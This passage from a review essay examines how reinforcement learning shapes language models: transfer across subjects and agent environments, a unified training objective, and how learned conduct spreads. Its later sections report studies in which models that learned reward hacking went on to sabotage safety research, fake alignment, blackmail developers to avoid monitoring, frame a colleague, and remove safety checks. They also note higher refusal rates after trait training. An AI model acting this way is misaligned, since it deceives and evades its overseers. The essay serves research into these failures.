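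| Overall | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Overall, after identical SFT and RL | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 19% over the starting model and 17% over continued pre-training are relative, equal to 5.7 and 5.2 points. The advantage over continued pre-training is only 1 point in maths. It is large in science, partly because continued pre-training lowered those scores. The overall figure also counts science twice, because it includes two ways of scoring the same tests. After the same later training, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points.

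The gain also shrank in a larger Nvidia model with 12 billion weights. RLP raised its science average from 34.5 to 57.3, but after both versions went through the later stages, the scores were 58.9 without RLP and 64.5 with it. SFT and RL would evidently have produced much of the early gain anyway.

Still, the objective made some difference on identical text. RLP uses much more computation per token, since the model has to write its reasoning, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that it kept its lead when continued pre-training got 35 times as much data to compensate for the extra computation. They can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice in reasoning, because only one of the two models wrote anything before predicting. A useful control would train a third model to imitate reasoning that another model had written for the same documents. We also can't tell from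 these tests whether RLP avoids damaging other abilities, because they cover only maths, science and general knowledge.

### One objective for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that the difference in objective is less fundamental than it looks. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem x, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy gradient from the first section is then the gradient of p. Dividing it by p gives the gradient of log p:

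$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{+}}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

π_θ⁺ is the model's distribution over attempts, restricted to the correct ones. The right-hand side is exactly the direction that SFT would follow if its dataset consisted of the model's current correct attempts. RL that maximizes log p, a method called MaxRL, is therefore imitation of the model's own successes. The ordinary policy gradient does the same but multiplies each problem's contribution by p, so a problem with a 50% success rate counts 25 times as much as one with a 2% rate.

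In practice, each correct attempt gets a weight of 1 divided by the observed success rate, so one success in four attempts gets a weight of 4. Each token of web text and written demonstrations gets a weight of 1. A single loss then covers every stage, and a developer chooses only how much of each source to use and when. The usual sequence of stages is the special case of using one source at a time.

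This fits Shenfeld's finding that 1–0 Reinforce behaves like GRPO, and it turns most of the disagreement about objectives into one about data. But nobody can collect these data in advance, because they depend on what the model can do at each moment. A verifier also has to pick out the successes. As in GRPO, a problem that the model fails on every attempt yields no update.

Song and colleagues tested whether mixing the sources helps in practice. They trained a model with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked reasoning puzzles, then used RL on new combinations of the same reasoning steps. Staged versions went through these sources in sequence, while unified versions mixed the worked puzzles into the last part of pre-training and kept using them during RL. After RL, the best unified versions solved more puzzles than the staged versions, including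 puzzles larger than any in training. However, staged versions were more accurate on the main puzzles at intermediate computing budgets.

Both approaches used the same objective, MaxRL, and differed only in the timing and proportions of their data, so comparing them gives good evidence that timing and proportions matter. The comparison somewhat favours the unified approach, though, because its best result was picked from a larger set of tested mixtures than the six staged versions.

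The staged model most likely to look superior did so before RL on the main puzzles, but then fell behind the best unified models. Mixing also reduced forgetting. The unified models predicted general text about as well as a model that had never seen the puzzles, while even the best staged version had become substantially worse.

A second experiment used a model with 760 million weights and mixed small amounts of web text, code, maths and reasoning into RL on maths problems. When the added text made up at most 5% of the tokens, maths accuracy was nearly unchanged and the model got better at predicting similar text, whereas the staged model got worse. Coding accuracy fell as the share of added text rose. All the models then went through the same RL on coding. Those trained on a mixture started lower than the staged model but finished higher on both coding tests.

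The team also tried to get the same benefits with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Stronger penalties reduced the damage to text prediction, but the strongest also greatly reduced accuracy in maths, and none matched the mixture. If closeness to the base model were all that mattered, the penalty should have worked about as well, so at this small scale, continuing to train on broad text did more than keep the model close to the base.

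## How far skills learned by RL carry to other subjects and environments

Huan and colleagues found that RL on maths also improved coding. Because they trained on only one subject, they couldn't tell whether maths is unusually good training for other subjects or coding is unusually easy to improve. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each of six subjects and tested every model on all six (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*).

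### Six subjects

The subjects were maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model reads a short program and, without running it, works out its output or the input that produced a given output. The researchers drew 3,000 problems from each subject and ran RL on Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights until accuracy levelled off.

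The models improved at maths, programming and science even when the RL problems came from another subject. They improved substantially at logic, simulation and table questions only when they trained on that kind of problem. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to what pre-training covered. Web text contains a lot of maths, code and science, so RL on almost anything can bring those abilities out. Logic grids and table questions are rarer, so RL has to teach them. Zhang's team gave a similar account based on synthetic arithmetic, but here the evidence comes from ordinary models and real subjects. RL on the full mixture of subjects also let models solve more of one kind of logic puzzle than their base models could, even with many attempts at each puzzle.

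The simulation result complicates the explanation, because pre-training text contains a lot of code, yet practice at writing programs did little to improve predictions of what programs output. Familiarity with a topic may not be enough for skills to carry over if the task is unfamiliar. The researchers also had to guess how much text on each subject Qwen2.5's pre-training included.

They also chose the final version of each model by its average score on 13 test tasks. This favours versions that transfer well, so the failures to transfer are more convincing than the successes.

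Removing problems that were too easy improved performance on the trained subject but harmed transfer to others. Zhang's advice to train at the edge of competence may also harm transfer, at least if a developer trains the model on only one subject.

### From checkable answers to open conversation

Amodei told Patel that skills from verifiable tasks already carry over to tasks that nobody can check automatically. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came close to a clean test of this claim. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same RL algorithm on 5,000 prompts in each run, and varied the source of the prompts and the reward independently. The reward was either a check against a known answer or a score from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given the known answer.

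| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
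| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

(The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference model's.)

Yin and colleagues emphasize that chat practice improved maths and programming about as much as maths practice did, but the model trained on maths was much weaker in conversation than the one trained on chat. Maths practice, which used checked answers, kept a small lead only on AIME, the hardest maths test, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

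The same figures support Amodei's view more when compared with the model before RL. Practice on maths with checked answers produced 45% of the gain that chat practice produced on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% of it on Arena-Hard, although no part of the maths training rewarded good conversation. Some of this gain probably came from learning to give a complete answer, which a base model often doesn't do. Chat requests are also very different from planning a mission to Mars. The percentages depend on the judge, too. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for maths practice and 21.9 for chat practice, although the order stayed the same.

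Training on chat seems to bring out an existing programming ability more than it teaches a new one. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the programming score from 58.5 to 83.5, and using 5,000 brought no further gain. The conversation score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger set also meant more training steps. In maths, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the test problems to 20.0% after chat training, so the gain didn't come only from tidier formatting.

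If RL on chat improves coding, a coding gain after RL on maths doesn't show that anything specific to maths carried over. Cheng's experiment supports this caution, since maths, programming and science all improved after RL on other subjects. A study of transfer from maths should therefore include an RL run on something unrelated for comparison, and attribute only the additional gain to maths.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

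All of these tasks involve answering one prompt. An agent also has to learn which actions an environment allows and how it responds to them. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one of five environments and then ran them in all five. Their environments were a web shop (WebShop), questions answered with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (AlfWorld) and a grid world in which the agent moves around and handles objects (BabyAI). The 7-billion-weight model scored as follows:

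| RL environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

RL raised the larger model's score by an average of about 41 points in the environment used for training and about 3 points in the others. The 3-billion-weight model gained 51 and 3 points, respectively. Most of the larger model's gain in other environments was on BabyAI, which requires little background knowledge and gives the agent a list of available actions. Without BabyAI as a test environment, that gain averages less than 2 points.

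Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was far stronger. Averaged over the five environments, RL on easy tasks alone raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on hard tasks by about 40 points, compared with about 45 for RL on the hard tasks themselves. The models had evidently learned a lot that applied to most tasks within each environment, but little of it was useful elsewhere.

The best transfer between environments was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose by 18 points. Before RL, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar and get irrelevant products. After practising on search questions, it searched for the key details and extracted the right information from the results. Both environments need this skill, much like the shared method that helped Sun's model with its tape puzzles.

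The worst result came from training on BabyAI, which lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi's team suggests that the model came to rely on BabyAI's list of available actions and then failed to choose valid actions without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-weight model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, though it cut that model's AlfWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5.

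Models also lost track of their progress more often in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues had another model classify the failures. In WebShop, 4.3% of failures involved forgotten or contradictory steps for agents trained there, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

### Training in several environments

The same team then trained the 7-billion-weight model with RL in two environments in sequence, testing all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of RL lowered the score in the first environment by about 2 points on average. The largest drop was 9 points, in TextCraft after later training on SearchQA. Training on WebShop and then TextCraft produced a slightly higher TextCraft score than training on TextCraft alone (82.5 against 80.9), and the WebShop score barely fell.

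These runs are also a very small test of whether training in more environments improves transfer, because each pair leaves three environments unseen. Averaged over all the pairs, scores in unseen environments rose 3.8 points from their level before RL, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment, so adding a second environment barely improved transfer.

The choice and order of environments mattered more. Training on AlfWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than either did alone. Training on TextCraft alone raised it to 38.3, but training on BabyAI afterward brought it down to 23.0. Putting BabyAI before SearchQA rather than after it changed the TextCraft score by nearly 16 points. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an environment with detailed feedback to one with strict rules and little feedback, but one pair of environments can't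 establish a general rule.

Training on a random mixture of the five environments gave strong scores in all of them, and training on them one after another did about as well. These results are useful to a developer who knows which environments matter, but they can't show transfer to new ones, because no environment was left out of training.

### When practice in one environment harms the others

Liu and colleagues got a worse result in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld. Over seven RL runs, the success rate in the training environment rose by an average of 36 points. In other environments, 16 of 18 scores fell, and the average score fell by 6 points.

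The two studies even got opposite results on the same pair of environments. RL on household chores raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 in Xi's experiment and lowered it from 34.4 to 15.2 in one of Liu's runs. The difference may come from the starting models. Liu's Llama model could hardly use WebShop at first, so the team gave it 20 steps of RL there before the experiment, and this new skill may have been fragile. When the team also gave the model SFT that included WebShop episodes, the same household RL lowered its score only from 38.3 to 30.5.

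An earlier training stage can protect the skills it covers but leave others more likely to decline during RL. The extra SFT covered WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld but not Sokoban. After RL on WebShop, the model with this SFT fell from 14.1 to 9.0 on Sokoban, while the model without it rose slightly, from 12.5 to 12.8.

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that would predict how well other skills survived. They settled on how much text the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task requires, which they estimated from the length of attempts:

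| RL environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Rank for scores in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Realism didn't predict the ranking. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, yet RL on it preserved performance in SciWorld better than RL in the more realistic ALFWorld. Differences in how much the models had learned didn't fully explain the ranking either. When the team trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there matched or exceeded the gains in WebShop and ALFWorld, scores elsewhere still held up better.

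But with only four environments, many other properties would fit the same ranking. The planning measure is especially weak because ALFWorld's 42.0 steps are barely fewer than SciWorld's 43.5. Failed attempts also count as the maximum of 50 steps, so a high step count can come from long plans or from frequent failure.

The team tested the effect of the amount of text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in about half of the attempts. In 11 of 15 comparisons, the model did better in environments where it hadn't trained. After RL in the shop, for example, one model scored 25.8 in ALFWorld with the added text and 17.0 without it. This is much better evidence than the ranking, though the benefit may come from practice at ignoring distractions rather than from reading more text. Even with the added text, the model scored lower than it had before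 RL in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

Written reasoning helped more in several cases. One model trained in ALFWorld, a household simulation, scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without it. Another model did slightly better in ALFWorld itself without reasoning, at 77% against 73%. The model could evidently learn shortcuts that worked only in ALFWorld.

### Learning to predict an environment's responses

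In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports faster and wider transfer, but on a different task. The model reads an agent's action and predicts what the environment will return, such as the error message after a faulty command. It doesn't choose any actions. The team ran RL only on records from a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer, and tested predictions in three other settings as well:

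| What the model predicts | Before RL | After RL on terminal records |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Results of software engineering steps | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Search results | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Responses from connected tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The Qwen team concludes that RL strengthened the model's general knowledge of how environments respond. But the speed of the change suggests that the model may simply have learned what a good prediction looks like, including how much detail the grading rewarded, and then applied this to knowledge it already had. The starting model had no special training in this kind of prediction, and gains in the other settings appeared within the first 10 steps, which leaves little time to learn from terminal records how a search engine behaves.

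Better prediction could still make a better agent, because an agent that foresees an error can avoid it. After RL on prediction tasks, a model with 35 billion weights improved by 3 to 13 points on all seven acting benchmarks tested. Three of the seven were of a kind not included in the prediction training. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the share of correct predictions in the model's own reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, which fits the proposed explanation. But the paper doesn't compare these gains with those from an equal amount of RL on an unrelated task, a comparison that matters in light of Yin's chat results.

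The team also used its prediction model as a simulator and trained agents inside it. In one experiment, the model simulated search engines full of fictional facts, so agents couldn't answer from memory. An agent trained only with these simulated search engines improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a benchmark of real web searches, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6.

This supports one part of Patel's idea of dreaming, in which a model practises in a simulation of its job. Skills learned in a simulated environment can carry over to a real one of the same kind. However, the simulator had learned from more than 10 million records of real interactions, and no such collection exists for most jobs. The simulator also needed detailed instructions about how to behave. Without them, training in simulation lowered the model's score on a benchmark of 32 software applications from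 32.4 to 31.5.

### Increasing the number of environments

Amodei's view doesn't predict that RL in one web shop will produce a general agent. It predicts that transfer will grow as developers add more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* states the reasoning formally. Extra tasks in one environment E₀ improve V(E₀), the agent's expected performance there, while training across many environments improves the average

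$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\left[V_\pi(E)\right]$$

Here π is the policy and p(E) is the distribution from which the developer draws environments. This gives a reason to expect success in new environments drawn from the same distribution, but not in environments that the distribution doesn't cover. For example, a set of a thousand office programs may not cover running a shop.

*RLVE* provides the best-controlled evidence that training in more environments improves performance on held-out ones. Each of its environments can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain why training in few environments did worse. But the environments all pose reasoning problems with checkable answers, so the result doesn't show whether the same holds for long tasks in unfamiliar software.

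*Agent-World* (2026) tests tool use with far more environments, increasing the number from 0 to 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with large gains from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 500 environments and smaller ones after that. About half of the improvement came from one web-search benchmark, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, so the benefit was less evenly spread than the average suggests. The large gains between 10 and 500 environments suggest that Xi's second environment may have added so little because two environments are too few for breadth to have much effect.

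The flattening after 500 environments looks real, because the number of environments grew by similar factors from 100 to 500 (fivefold) and from 500 to 1,978 (about fourfold). The cause is less clear, but the model may have been too small to benefit further, or the later environments may have resembled the earlier ones.

Smaller increases in the number of environments have given similar but weaker evidence. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares sets of 50, 75 and 85 environments for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. Scores on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase. The paper describes diminishing returns, but the last increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the first, so we would expect a smaller gain anyway. Each run also combined SFT with RL, so the results don't isolate the effect of RL. *EnvScaler* (2026) also varies the number of environments,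 but only for SFT.

None of these studies fully separates the effect of training on more varied environments from the effect of training on environments that resemble the test. Someone who builds 500 tool-use environments will probably include several with tools like those in a benchmark. A higher score could then mean that the model learned to handle unfamiliar tools, or that training covered more of the tools in the test. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to retrain the model without the environments most similar to each test and measure how much of the gain remained.

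### What small open models can show about the large laboratories

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.7 to 35 billion weights. It shows that RL can produce very large gains in one environment and almost none in another, so a laboratory can't infer general skill from success in the environments it trains on. Training in more environments helps skills carry over, at least with puzzles and tool use.

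These results don't show how much transfer a much larger model would get from thousands of environments. Within the range tested, size made little difference to transfer. Xi's models gained about the same in unseen environments at 3 and 7 billion weights, and Cheng's pattern was similar at 7 and 32 billion. But this may not hold for much larger models, since GPT-3's larger versions benefited far more from worked examples than its smallest one did. Size may have a similar effect in RL. In *EnvScaler*, RL after SFT slightly lowered the smallest model's score on one of three benchmarks, while a larger model gained on all three. The paper suggests that weaker models learn poorer strategies from noisy rewards, and that these strategies transfer badly.

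The model family also matters. Cheng's, Yin's and Xi's main results all come from Qwen models, whose abilities are unusually easy to bring out, as the experiments with random rewards showed. Liu's Llama models mostly got worse outside their training environment. Liu's results therefore underestimate how far skills will carry in a model that behaves more like Qwen, and Xi's overestimate it in a model whose new skills are as fragile as those of Liu's Llama models.

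Outsiders can't tell how far skills carry over just by testing the laboratories' own models. A commercial model may handle an unfamiliar accounting program because skills carried over from other software, or because its developer bought an environment that imitates accounting programs. The score would be the same in both cases, and only the developer has the list of training environments that would show which explanation is right.

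## How conduct learned by RL spreads beyond the training tasks

Skills that Xi's agents learned by RL in one environment helped little in the others. But RL can change a model's conduct, such as whether it lies, cheats or admits that it is unsure, and these changes seem to generalize more widely. One likely reason is that an agent needs new knowledge to do well in an unfamiliar environment, whereas a model that already knows how to lie and how to tell the truth only has to change how often it does each.

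### From cheating on tests to unrelated misconduct

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in the study that learned to cheat in coding environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment, and they first saw it after SFT on insecure code.

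Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They ran GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role. Misconduct in these situations rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in the runs where it never learned to.

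A small change to the training prompt, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that hadn't learned to. This suggests that what spreads depends on what the cheating means in its context, as well as on which answers earn a reward. The benefit may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

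In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran RL on OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in a single field, such as law or car maintenance. In many of these runs, the model began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The reward was only a score for each answer and did not describe this wider misconduct, so the team suspects that RL drew on a pattern already in the model.

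Real reward hacking had a milder effect in the same study. A model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks scored 0% on the main misconduct test, but it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a target. Different tests may partly explain the gap between this result and Jose and Stastny's. Wang and colleagues' main test checks for malicious or unethical answers to 44 questions, while a scenario with an opportunity for blackmail gives the model something to gain from misbehaving.

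### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI later tested whether good conduct spreads as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate realistic conversations in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing. The conversations tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and made up 5% of one model's RL data. A comparison model was trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

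On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 60.7 and the comparison model 40.6. On 53 other tests of honesty, cheating, safety and health, the trait-trained model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain on these other tests was nearly half the 20.1-point gain on the new conversations, while the corresponding share in Xi's agent experiments was about 7%. That difference is large, although the models and scales differ too much for an exact comparison.

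Two further runs tested whether shared subject matter explained the gains. In one, all the trait conversations were about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, it scored 40.0 for avoiding reward hacks, compared with 13.6 for the comparison model. Its gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment could easily have been chance. The other run left out health and science, and the model still improved on health and mental-health tests. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the transfer from health surprised them at first.

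Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when the team rewarded the trait, but none did when it trained on the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness, so the reward made the difference. This comparison is better controlled than most between SFT and RL because the prompts and the type of training stayed the same.

But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, and had built many of them itself, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without its training data.

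### Characters learned in pre-training

The leading explanation for this kind of spread is the persona selection model, which applies the selection view to conduct. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set it out for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments, a model has to learn how different kinds of people behave, including which traits go together. Later training changes which kind of character the model portrays when it answers as an assistant. The account predicts that reinforcing an answer will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, in other ways too.

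One version of the idea treats training as Bayesian updating:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Here c is a type of character, x is the prompt and y is the answer that training reinforces. Suppose there are only two characters, and training reinforces one act of cheating (the numbers are invented):

| | Honest character | Dishonest character |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 99% | 1% |
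| Chance of cheating without permission | 1% | 90% |
| Probability after cheating without permission | 52% | 48% |
| Chance of cheating with permission | 80% | 90% |
| Probability after cheating with permission | 99% | 1% |

Cheating is strong evidence that a model is dishonest, but almost none if the model had permission to cheat. This would explain why inoculation, which gives that permission during training, can work even though the model learns the same cheats. Training changes weights gradually instead of applying Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version of this explanation is probably too strong.

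The account also explains some cases of spread that don't involve morals. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to use archaic bird names. The model also gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence of how misconduct spreads by looking inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They looked for features that became more active after SFT on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misconduct was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. These tests used SFT. The evidence for RL is thinner and comes from o3-mini's written reasoning,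 where the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona after training on bad answers.

Jose and Stastny came closer to testing the whole chain. Before RL, they trained a model on synthetic documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances. After the model learned to reward hack during RL, it showed those stances. So when RL rewards a behavior, the associations a model has learned from text can determine what else changes.

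In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could raise or lower the rate of misconduct in four open models by adjusting single features, raising it to as much as 62% in models that had been well behaved. But fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misconduct, while fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. Perhaps a model learns much more about its own role from answers given in the assistant's place than from documents written by somebody else. If so, the format of the training data matters as well as the character in it.

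Marks and colleagues do not claim that characters explain everything a model does. RL can teach a network with random starting weights, which has no characters to draw on, to play superhuman chess. A long enough RL stage might therefore also give a language model tendencies that no character in its pre-training text had. They saw no sign that their character-based account became less useful during 2025, when the amount of RL grew substantially, but they are unsure whether it will remain useful.

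### Style, caution and overlapping tests

A narrower explanation, that the model picks up a style, probably accounts for some of the misaligned answers but not most of them. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misconduct in GPT-4o, about six related to sarcasm, satire or mocking exaggeration. A model trained on terrible advice may therefore be imitating parody, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. However, Wang and colleagues excluded satirical answers as incoherent before they measured misconduct. Models trained on subtle errors were also slightly more misaligned than models trained on obvious ones, even though they gave fewer satirical answers.

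The model trained on beneficial traits may simply have become more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where neither model refused, and found gains on 19 of 20 tests, averaging 11 points. But seven of the 20 tests measured the traits the model was trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points, with practically no gain on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, but they may explain much of it on some tests.

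The tests may also favour the same behaviour as the training, even when their subjects differ. For example, a reward for truthfulness in medical conversations and a test of honesty about code both favour a model that admits failure. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits lie behind many kinds of good conduct. Their data support that hypothesis only modestly. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between 33 alignment tests was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but far too low for a single trait to dominate.

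Gains were also smaller on prompts from real use, averaging 3.6 points on the 16 tests built from such data, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit, though they may also have left more room for improvement. The same training also raised the score on a software engineering benchmark from 23.4 to 30.5. Honesty and fairness have no obvious connection to programming skill, so some of the change may be a general increase in care.

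A model can also learn many kinds of misconduct but show them only in certain situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used SFT to train GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, but it gave none when the question was about a road trip. The misaligned answers went well beyond bad recipes, but they appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data.

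### Limiting the spread

Such broad transfer is good only if the reward is right. A flaw in a set of programming tests can affect how a model behaves as a trading assistant, even though nobody rewarded misconduct in that role. The most reliable remedy is to fix the flaw. Jose and Stastny's models stayed well behaved after RL in a repaired version of the environment. But developers won't find every flaw, and the other remedies are less reliable.

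Inoculation can leave misconduct that ordinary tests miss. In the SFT experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, statements worded like the inoculation prompt could bring bad behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but persisted when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which are usual in RL.

More training on good examples has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned through SFT on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misconduct to 0.1% on their main test. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. These models also passed the standard tests, but could still misbehave when a prompt asked for an answer in the form of code.

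Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the problem before RL began. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model accepted this view and defended it when challenged, so a developer who had only asked for its opinion would have expected it to behave better after RL. Instead it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and other misconduct that they were meant to break.

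RL may also make conduct harder to change. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 39.5 to 14.4, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 45.5 to 33.6. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that RL can entrench a character, and warn that it could entrench a harmful one too. The 120 examples quickly repaired a model that a short round of SFT had misaligned, but misconduct that builds up over a long RL run may take much more to undo.

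## How the two stages together produce learning within the context window

The transfer described so far depends on what a model's weights already encode when it is given a new task. Amodei's claim also requires the model to learn whatever it lacks from its context window. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, did this in a simple way when examples in its prompt helped it restore distorted words. RL can give a model practice at finding information that isn't in the prompt.

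### Why text prediction rewards learning from context

The start of a document makes the rest much easier to predict. If a page gives one person's name and then their nationality, it will probably do the same for the next person. A model that picks up the pattern gets a lower loss than one that treats every sentence separately, so pre-training favors, millions of times, a model that works out what kind of document it is reading.

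Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory. They call the hidden property of a document its concept, and describe the model's prediction as an average over the possible concepts c:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the right prediction if the concept is c. The second is the probability of c, given the prompt so far.

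Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that only two kinds of document matter: 20% give a nationality after each name, and 80% give a profession. Each answer in the prompt has a probability of 50% in a nationality document and 5% in a profession document. "Polish" after Marie Curie's name has a probability of 60% in the first kind and 2% in the second. After one example, the weight is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for nationality documents and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for profession documents, which makes nationality 71% likely.

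| Examples in the prompt | Probability that the task is nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 71% | 43% |
| 2 | 96% | 58% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 60% |

The weights stay the same throughout, and only the text the network is processing changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account from toy problems to large language models.

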